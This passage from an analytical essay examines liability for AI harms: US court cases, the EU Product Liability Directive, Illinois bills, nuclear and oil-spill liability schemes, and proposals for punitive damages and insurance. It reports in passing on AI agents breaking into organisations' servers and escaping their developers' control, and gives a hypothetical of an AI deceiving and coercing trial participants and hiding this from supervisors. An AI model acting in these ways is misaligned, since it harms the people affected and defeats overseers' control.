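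The First Amendment may be a stronger defence. It restricts the government's power to punish speech, including through damages awarded in private lawsuits. Developers can argue that a chatbot's output is their speech, or that users have a right to receive it whoever the speaker is. According to the reporter Cutinello, a witness told Illinois legislators that liability for ideas produced by AI would "undoubtedly violate the First Amendment".

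Hilbert discusses an objection by two scholars, Austin and Levy, who argue that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what they are saying, and that engineers don't know what a model will write. So the more developers insist that nobody could have predicted an output, the harder it is for them to claim they chose to express it. They can still invoke their users' rights, which don't depend on what the engineers knew.

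A federal court in Florida considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose son killed himself after using Character.AI. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech so early in the case, as Hilbert records. The Indian Express reported this as a ruling that the output wasn't protected speech, but she had only declined to accept the defence before hearing more evidence.

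Conway also let the product liability claims continue where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed technology while knowing the risks. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges don't have to follow.

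Hilbert believes American courts are converging on holding AI companies responsible, and cites four leading cases. But only *K.G.M.* reached a verdict, and it was about social media. In *Garcia* and the cases over TikTok's recommendations and Workday's software for screening job applicants, judges decided only that claims could go ahead. These rulings are setbacks for the companies, because many suits fail at that point and surviving ones often settle, but they don't establish what a developer owes to anyone.

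The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. People have since filed dozens of suits that link AI assistants to suicides or psychotic episodes, according to Hilbert. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people a week. The estimate makes it hard for OpenAI to say it couldn't foresee that vulnerable people would use ChatGPT, but each family still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the illness.

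Florida, a public-interest group and, since 16 November, California are also suing OpenAI in cases that cite its agents' break-ins. The plaintiffs mostly want court orders and penalties, so the rulings may not do much to clarify what OpenAI owes the organisations its agents broke into. The courts could also settle whether an agent's break-in counts as speech. That question is easier, because a company would have trouble persuading a judge that breaking into a server is an expression of ideas rather than an action.

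### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive states that software is a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Whether software counts as a product is one of the main uncertainties in American liability law. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under rules from 1985.

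A victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In judging this, a court can consider how the product keeps learning after release. A manufacturer that controls updates can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a necessary security update.

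Under the directive, if a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A patient in Europe would therefore have a much better chance of finding out what went wrong than one who had to explain the model's behaviour unaided.

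The hospital would gain nothing from the directive, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so the hospital's deleted records wouldn't count even if an individual doctor owned them.

Developers have some defences. In most member states, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is close to Matthias's argument, though the company must show more than its own ignorance. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It treats software, but not information, as a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is more like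 a bad book than a faulty machine, and courts will have to decide how far to accept that argument.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more claimants. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to deal with national claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Companies could have used it as well as individuals, and so could victims of discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital would have to rely on its own country's ordinary fault rules, which differ a good deal from one country to another.

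### Should the law protect developers or expose them?

Several prominent Americans say that existing law is enough to hold AI companies liable. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote in September that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". According to The Indian Express, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have also endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable.

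Those who say existing law is enough are right that courts can hear a claim without a special AI statute. The lawyers the newspaper interviewed thought that a developer whose agent hacks another company during a test could well be liable, particularly if its staff had warned about the danger. But a law can apply to a company and still be hard to use against it. The same lawyers were less sure about liability for open models that other people have changed. Catherine Sharkey, a liability expert at New York University, expects fully autonomous agents to strain many existing rules. The claim that existing law is enough can also mean either that prosecutors should use that law, as Khan intends, or that legislators needn't add to it.

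Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, says the bill would classify AI systems as products. That would settle the point on which *Garcia* depended, but victims would still have to prove causation.

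Hawley's GUARD Act would make it a crime for companies to offer chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with children or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, as his office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Neither bill is known to have become law.

Illinois considered the opposite approach. Senate Bill 3444, which Cutinello describes as an OpenAI initiative, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting on its own in a way that would be a crime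 if a human did it.

Under the bill, a developer that published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests would not have been liable unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would have owed nothing. The developer would have written its own protocol, and the bill set no minimum level of safety that the protocol had to achieve.

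The bill would have removed developers' liability for negligence when the damage was greatest. If a careless developer's agent seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue under ordinary law, but if it injured 100 in the same way, none of them could recover anything for the developer's negligence.

There is a reasonable case for a narrower version, in which a legislature makes compliance with a good safety standard a defence. Judges and juries may not know what a careful developer should do, and a company that can't tell in advance what will satisfy them might avoid useful work. The defence would give it certainty. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures are entitled to do this but urge caution, because regulation can quickly fall behind the technology. SB 3444 offered the protection without requiring developers to meet a demanding standard.

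OpenAI defended the bill in a statement to CBS News, saying it wanted a consistent safety framework across states, which could inform a national one. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, and supported a rival bill that required independent audits. The bill Anthropic opposed would have given it the same protection as OpenAI, so it was arguing against its own legal interest, though its opposition may also have helped its reputation.

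The shield never reached a vote of the full Senate. Legislators extended its deadline three times, then on 22 May sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it in committee in mid-July. By then Illinois had adopted a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

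OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits from 2028. The bill contains no similar shield, but it also doesn't give victims a new way to sue. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Anyone injured by an AI system in Illinois will still have to bring an ordinary tort claim. A developer's breach of the new law might help prove negligence, since courts often treat violating a safety statute as evidence of carelessness.

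## How do nuclear power and oil production assign the cost of a disaster?

Someone who sues an AI developer has to find the right defendant, prove what it did wrong and hope it can pay. Congress tackled the same three problems for nuclear power in 1957, when the American industry was just starting. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per accident, and a bad accident could cost far more. The Price-Anderson Act required reactor operators to buy all the insurance they could get, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped the industry's liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

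### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The act uses channelling, a rule that directs all claims from an accident to one party, here the reactor's operator. A family living near the plant doesn't need to work out whether the operator, the designer or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the operator's cover also pays for anyone else who is liable.

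Under a 1966 amendment, victims of the most serious accidents don't have to prove that anyone was careless either. They need to show only that radioactive material from the plant caused their injury or damage, and how much it cost them. A similar rule for AI would let the patient in the hospital case claim from the developer without first establishing what the software firm and the warehouse did. But a reactor designer who never has to pay victims has less reason to be careful, so the operator or the regulator has to check the design.

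Under the US scheme described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, which costs about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's 95 large reactors split the rest equally per reactor, up to about $158 million each. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as the industry insuring itself.

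If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners may have to pay a 5% surcharge of about $7.9 million per reactor. After that the industry owes nothing more, and Congress has committed to deciding whether victims need further help.

| Who pays | $5 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners, in equal shares per reactor | $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
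| All reactor owners, through the surcharge | Nothing | $0.8 billion |
| Congress, if it chooses, or the victims | Nothing | $83.7 billion |

In the $5 billion accident, owners would pay $47.4 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors would owe $474 million for an accident at another company's plant. The company that caused the accident would owe the same amount per reactor as the other owners, although it would also lose its plant.

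Victims might wait years for some of the money. Federal regulations limit the owners' payments to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so owners would need two years to pay for the $5 billion accident and seven to pay their full share of the larger one. In both cases, a federal court would first have to approve a plan for prioritizing payments.

Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or accounts showing enough cash. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay the owner's share and take a lien (a legal claim) on its property. But a witness warned the United States Senate in 2002 that an accident might shut down reactors across the country, leaving a company that owned many of them without revenue just as its payment came due. This worry seems realistic, since Japan shut nearly all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

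Claims from the country's worst nuclear accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, never reached the second layer. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. In all, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. People with simple losses got their money quickly, but those who blamed the radiation for their cancers spent years in court and lost because they couldn't show they had received a high enough dose. The last case ended in 2003.

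### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because nuclear companies don't have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Arceneaux and colleagues collected operators' estimates of the economic damage the most severe accident could do outside their plants. The estimates ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. Under the cap, the industry would pay at most about $16.3 billion. The Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion of damage.

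The cap's value to the industry depends on how likely such accidents are. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. The $83.7 billion that owners wouldn't have to pay is then worth about $84,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth about $8.4 million. Economists' estimates have differed about tenfold. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year, and in 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million.

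Supporters of the cap reply that without it there would be neither nuclear plants nor a fund for victims. Arceneaux and colleagues record that power companies and their suppliers have told Congress since 1957 that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability. The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the claim. Critics can also ask why an industry that considers a disaster so unlikely needs protection from one, although a company may reasonably refuse even a tiny chance of losing everything.

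The argument about the fund is stronger. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, says about $16.1 billion is available and stresses that victims have one party to claim from. If a power company had $6 billion in assets and unlimited liability, its victims could collect at most $6 billion. Under Price-Anderson they could collect more than twice as much. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because victims gained an assured source of compensation in exchange for giving up the right to sue for unlimited damages.

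Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability. After Fukushima, the plant's owner, Tepco, couldn't pay its victims alone, so the government provided the money and took control of the company in 2012. Unlimited liability also hadn't made Tepco careful enough. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, but managers put off building defences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that blames the disaster partly on a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry and among its regulators.

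Price-Anderson is therefore better at compensating victims than at making operators careful. In the $5 billion accident, a company with one reactor would pay about 1% of the victims' losses. The rest of its motive to prevent accidents has to come from the risk of losing its licence and the value of its plant, and from pressure from other owners.

### Why reactor owners inspect each other

Since 1975, every reactor owner has had to share the cost of a large accident anywhere in the country. This should give owners a reason to check on each other, but Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it didn't lead them to set up an effective inspection system. An owner's share was then only $5 million per reactor, perhaps too little to justify the trouble.

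Three Mile Island changed the other owners' minds, even though they paid nothing towards it through the second layer. The accident turned the public against nuclear power and brought much stricter regulation, and both hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of what followed *Hostages of Each Other*. By the end of 1979 the owners had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their plants and spread good practice.

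INPO membership is voluntary in theory. But the NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to cover making their own sites safe and decontaminating them, and only one company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, currently sells it. That insurer accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. It is also a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so when a badly run plant has an accident, the other owners lose money.

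INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it can also turn to the regulator. In one case Trout describes, INPO passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the NRC, which can revoke licences, and this forced out two of the owner's senior executives.

INPO probably improved safety, but nobody seems to have separated its effect from everything else that changed. Trout calls the industry an unusually effective example of self-regulation, though he works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in that conclusion. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and operators gained experience. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that years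 of inspections by INPO and the NRC had missed.

INPO makes operators answer to each other, but not to the public. It keeps its inspection reports confidential, so people who live near a plant can't easily judge it for themselves. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to refuse a campaign group's request for INPO reports.

The system also needs a regulator strong enough to act on a warning. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants* reports that the NRC has been losing experienced staff and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs.

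### Could AI developers share the cost in the same way?

Like reactor owners, frontier developers are few and share a reputation, as Anthropic's warning to investors about an industry-wide backlash suggests. The largest could also afford to contribute to a fund. If five developers had to raise the $15 billion that reactor owners would provide, each would owe $3 billion, a small part of what Meta spends on equipment in a year. However, a default by one developer would cost the fund a fifth of its money, and even the full $15 billion would cover only 1.5% of a trillion-dollar accident.

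Getting developers to inspect each other would be harder. In 1979 most American power companies had regional monopolies, so they could show another company's engineers how they ran a plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival would learn the methods they most want to keep secret. Antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, might also restrict these inspections. Trout sees the beginnings of an AI equivalent of INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but thinks it has "a very long way to go".

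Nuclear insurers also know much more about their risks than AI insurers do. By the end of 2018, the nuclear industry's insurance pool had received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid out about $522 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, and use those rates to estimate the chance of a meltdown. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5% chance of reactor core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. AI insurers have only a few years of incidents to study, and developers may replace a model before its insurer has learned much about it.

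A reactor also stays in one place, so officials know who lives nearby, and they can measure how much radiation has escaped. Even so, sick people near Three Mile Island couldn't prove that radiation had caused their illnesses. Harm from an AI agent would often be even harder to trace, because the agent isn't confined to one place.

Channelling liability seems easier to copy than the insurance, because a legislature can name a responsible party without knowing how likely an accident is. It would still have to choose between the developer and the deployer. Several proposals for AI liability borrow from the nuclear model in different ways. Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear operator remains liable when its poor security lets someone else cause harm, and they think AI developers should likewise answer for misuse of their systems. That would be reasonable where a developer could have prevented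 the misuse, but much harder to apply to an open-weight model that a stranger has modified.

### Why BP paid so much for Deepwater Horizon

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014), which regulates offshore drilling, the act covers everything from spill response to compensation for those injured. The company responsible for an offshore well must pay the whole cost of removing the oil, however careful it was, and must pay for other damage up to a cap.

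This other damage includes lost income, so a fisherman or a hotel owner can claim for a bad season after a spill without owning the polluted water. A legislature could give victims of AI accidents a similar right, which would let the hospital claim for its postponed operations.

In 2014, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management raised the cap on liability for damage from offshore oil spills from $75 million to $134 million. It raised the cap again in 2023, to $167.8 million, to keep up with inflation, according to its *Oil Spill Financial Responsibility Adjustment of the Limit of Liability*. A federal trust fund covers damage above the cap, as Petroleum News' *BOEM increases offshore oil spill liability* explains. Most of the fund's money comes from a tax on oil, so the industry contributes before an accident, but careful companies pay the same tax per barrel as careless ones.

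The cap does not apply if the company caused the spill through gross negligence (extreme carelessness), wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule. Before operating in federal waters, the company must prove it could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on how much oil its facilities could spill. It can do this with insurance, a bond or its own assets.

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP later put its total cost at about $65 billion, more than 800 times the $75 million liability cap.

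Much of that money was never subject to the cap. BP spent about $14 billion on the response and clean-up, and it paid billions more in fines and penalties. BP also gave up the cap in 2010, before any court had ruled on it. Under pressure from President Obama, it agreed that June to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. It had strong reasons to cooperate, because it needed the government's permission to keep drilling in American waters. BP would probably have lost the cap's protection anyway. It pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012, and a federal judge ruled in 2014 that it had been grossly negligent.

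BP could also afford to pay, having made a profit of more than $16 billion the year before. It had a great deal to lose and was still grossly negligent, which is a reason not to rely on liability alone, even when the company is rich.

### If the operator had been small

Suppose the well had belonged to a company with $300 million in assets and $150 million of insurance as proof that it could pay. Creditors and victims together could have collected at most $450 million from it. At the time, the trust fund could spend up to $1 billion on any one spill, which would have brought the total to $1.45 billion. That is about a tenth of what BP spent on the response and clean-up alone, and would have left little for fishermen and hotels. The company's partners and contractors might have paid some of the rest, as BP's did. The national commission that investigated the disaster also thought a company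 with less money would probably have gone bankrupt long before paying for all the damage.

The cap would hardly have mattered to such a company, because it would have run out of money with or without one. Raising the cap affects only companies that can pay more. For small companies, the amount they must guarantee before drilling matters more, as the Texas bonding rules showed on land.

The largest AI developers are more like BP, and Character.AI was more like the small operator. A legislature could require both kinds of company to prove they can pay before they release a dangerous model. It could also copy the rule that a careless company loses its liability cap. But part of that rule depends on detailed safety regulations that a company could break, and few of those apply to frontier developers.

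The size of the guarantee would be hard to set. Engineers can estimate how much oil might escape from a well, and regulators use that figure to decide how much money its operator must have available. No similar measure exists for the harm an AI model could do. An oil spill is also much easier to trace than a break-in like the one at Medicare; everyone knew within hours whose well had exploded in the Gulf.

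## Could liability reform and insurance make developers pay for catastrophic risk?

Victims can't collect full damages for a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible, and they can't collect anything if the disaster destroys the legal system. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, proposes collecting damages earlier, from companies whose models cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Under his proposal, frontier developers would be strictly liable for the harm their models cause and would have to carry insurance, with the required coverage rising with the danger a model could pose. Juries could also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked.

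### Why not rely on negligence?

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to check whether an AI developer followed well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Courts already treat car accidents this way. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have done. Because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, a developer could follow every accepted practice, release a dangerous model and owe nothing for the harm it caused.

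Strict liability would give the developer a reason to invent precautions that no other company uses, or to wait six months for better ones.

Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would do part of this. The developer would be liable if the victim proved that the AI system did something that would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. In the hospital case, if neither the warehouse nor the software firm could have foreseen the intrusion, the hospital could hold the developer liable without identifying a precaution the developer had missed.

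Supporters of strict liability tend to overlook that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it could do this by raising the cost of insuring against injury. If companies passed that cost on, their customers would pay higher prices. This worry is fair for people who use AI products but weaker for bystanders, who would gain a right to compensation without buying anything.

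### Where the extra billion comes from

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1,000 billion. The expected harm is:

- from the accident, 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million
- from the catastrophe, 0.00001 × $1,000 billion = $10 million

Ordinary damages would charge the developer for the first amount. To charge it for the second as well, a court has to add something to the award after the accident. The accident has only one chance in a hundred of happening, so the addition must be a hundred times the $10 million:

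$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

If the accident happens, the developer pays $1.1 billion. Before the release it expects to pay 1% of that, or $11 million, which equals the harm it expects to cause. (This ignores the developer's own losses in the catastrophe.) A $4 million precaution that halved both chances would cut its expected payment by $5.5 million, so it would take the precaution. With ordinary damages alone, the cut would be only $0.5 million, so it would not take the precaution.

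Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*. The punitive damages owed to a particular victim are

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, here $10 million.
- CP is the victim's own loss, here $100 million if there is a single victim.
- CT is the total expected harm from accidents that the developer could pay for.
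- EP measures how far precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all such accidents. With only one kind of accident, EP ÷ EA equals 1.

If CT is the accident's expected harm, $1 million, the formula gives $1 billion. But Weil also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $100 million and the victim gets only $10 million extra. The developer would then expect to pay $100,000 for a risk that costs everyone else $10 million.

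Weil's example follows the second reading. In it, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil multiplies the two to get $2 billion and divides it among the victims, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000. He doesn't adjust for the chance that the trial would go wrong, so his figure is right only if some such accident was practically certain. If its chance was 1%, the total addition should have been $200 billion. Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and the $1 billion calculation meets that aim.

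The size of the addition depends on how many survivable accidents, or warning shots, occur for each catastrophe.

| Warning shots per catastrophe | Extra award in each, for a $1,000 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion |

The first row is the example above, and in the last row the award would take most of the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that his scheme probably fails if there are only about ten warning shots per catastrophe. Later events suggest that warnings are fairly common, since OpenAI alone told California of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents. But Weil's scheme needs a victim with a loss that a court recognises, and few of those incidents seem to have produced one.

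A developer might also prevent the small accidents while leaving the catastrophe just as likely. In theory, cutting the chance of the accident to 0.1% would gain it nothing, because the extra award would rise to $10 billion and its expected payment would stay at $10 million. But if it eliminated the accidents, nobody could sue. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his scheme could encourage developers to prevent only the small accidents. His remedy is to give heavy weight to EP, so that juries add most to the award when preventing the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Juries would add a large amount if an AI system hid its deception from its supervisors, and little or nothing if it made an arithmetical error in a hospital bill.

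### How would a jury know the odds of a catastrophe?

Each side would bring experts, and the jury would choose between their estimates. Weil suggests that the experts start with specific ways the model could cause a disaster. For each one, they would use tests to estimate the probability that the model is capable of it and the probability that a capable model would do it. Multiplying both probabilities by the harm gives the expected loss, and adding up the expected losses for all the disasters considered gives a minimum for N. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the release.

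In *Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Weil argued that juries needn't be precise, because developers will still expect to pay about the right amount if juries' errors are as likely to be high as low. That works for small errors, but estimates of very rare events can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If half of juries put the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and half at 1 in a million, when the true chance is 1 in 100,000, they would award $10 billion and $100 million. The average is about $5 billion, five times the correct award of $1 billion.

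Weil's better reply is that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator that makes developers spend $3 billion on a precaution must believe that the danger justifies it. A jury would also know more than the regulator did, because it would have seen how the model failed. But a regulator can often defend a cheap precaution without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, whereas under Weil's scheme the choice between those estimates would change what the developer owes by a factor of 100.

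American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only against someone who acted with malice or recklessness, and Weil admits that victims of AI could seldom prove either. A state court or legislature could drop that requirement, but the Constitution would still limit how large punitive damages can be relative to the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be acceptable. The $1 billion addition is ten times the loss, and the addition in the clinical trial is 200 times. Weil points to precedents for high multiples, but a developer facing damages that large would certainly appeal.

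### Making rivals pay the remainder

A different proposal would leave ordinary damages as they are and find more people to pay them. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, models it on the American state associations that pay the customers of a failed insurer with money from the surviving ones. It would work like this:

1. A court finds a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe.
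2. The developer pays until it has nothing left.
3. The other frontier developers pay the rest.
4. A formula divides the remainder between them according to how risky each company is.

Suppose a catastrophe does $300 billion of harm and the developer responsible can pay $130 billion. Four other companies must pay the remaining $170 billion. If the formula gives them shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $68 billion, $51 billion, $34 billion and $17 billion. Victims are then compensated for all of their losses instead of 43%, provided the four companies can pay.

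A careful company could owe $17 billion for an accident it did nothing to cause. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that the formula would give safer companies a smaller share. But he suggests basing it on how much computing power a company uses, how large its models are and how much it earns from AI, which measure a company's size better than its care. A large developer that tested its models thoroughly could owe more than a small one that hardly tested. American banks pay for deposit insurance under a similar formula, but theirs also includes grades from government examiners who have inspected the bank, and nobody yet grades AI developers that way.

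Friedman also wants to give the companies a reason to monitor each other. They might agree on safety tests, share tools that make models easier to control, or set up a mutual insurer that charges careless members more. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law. But a developer that discovered a rival was about to release a dangerous model couldn't stop the release. And shared liability alone didn't get American reactor owners to inspect each other.

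Sharing the cost could also tempt a developer to take more risk. Friedman would prevent this by making the company at fault exhaust its own money first, so that it loses as much as it would today. He would consider exceptions where a bankruptcy might itself be dangerous, for example if a less scrupulous company could buy the failed developer's technology. In those cases, the other companies' payments could be loans to the developer. These exceptions would weaken the incentive, because every frontier developer would argue that it was too important to fail.

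### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge a careless company more, inspect its work, set conditions for cover, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to insure it. Trout gives several examples of insurers reducing risk. American car insurers tested how well cars survived crashes long before the federal road-safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer.

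He also cites many failures. Some drivers take less care once they have insurance, and insurers that cover company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have little effect on how careful companies are, and sometimes makes them less careful, but insurance against serious leaks and spills seems to make them safer. Michigan, for example, used to have a state fund that paid for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks. After it switched to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks, costly leaks fell by more than 20%, according to a 2011 study by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White.

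Trout concludes that insurers work hardest to prevent losses when they have a few large customers and could lose a great deal on any of them. People in the industry told him that policies worth more than about $100 million get far more attention. Insurers also need stable law to predict what they will have to pay for. They do worse when the danger changes quickly, criminals cause the harm, or claims arrive decades later, as with asbestos.

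Frontier AI meets some of these conditions because it has only a few large developers and its worst accidents would be enormous. But the technology changes every few months, and criminals will misuse it. Insurers are fairly good at pricing known dangers but much worse at pricing those nobody has thought of.

Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear without a law. He would require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally with a single specialist insurer that they own together. If several insurers competed, a developer could choose the one that scrutinized it least. He would also forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be inspecting itself.

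Compulsory insurance depends on liability too. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group that had suggested insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. If the law doesn't make a developer pay for a harm, the developer's liability insurer won't pay for it either and has no reason to prevent it.

### Is $20 billion of insurance enough?

The largest property and liability policies pay out a few billion dollars. Some companies combine several, but Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of coverage. He therefore asked whether an unexpected bill of that size would bankrupt a developer. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, that many start-ups couldn't, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if they could raise more money. In June 2026, however, Anthropic's cash and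 short-term investments were worth more than six times such a bill.

By this test, insurance could add little to what the largest developers can already pay. If a catastrophe did $1,000 billion of harm and the developer had $130 billion, a $20 billion policy would raise victims' compensation from 13% to 15% of the harm.

An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses above its limit. The $3 billion precaution that halves a 1% chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe would save an insurer with $20 billion at stake only $100 million in expected payouts, so the insurer couldn't cut the premium nearly enough to make the developer spend $3 billion. The power to refuse coverage matters more than the price, because if insurance were compulsory, an insurer could stop the release by refusing to cover a developer that didn't take the precaution.

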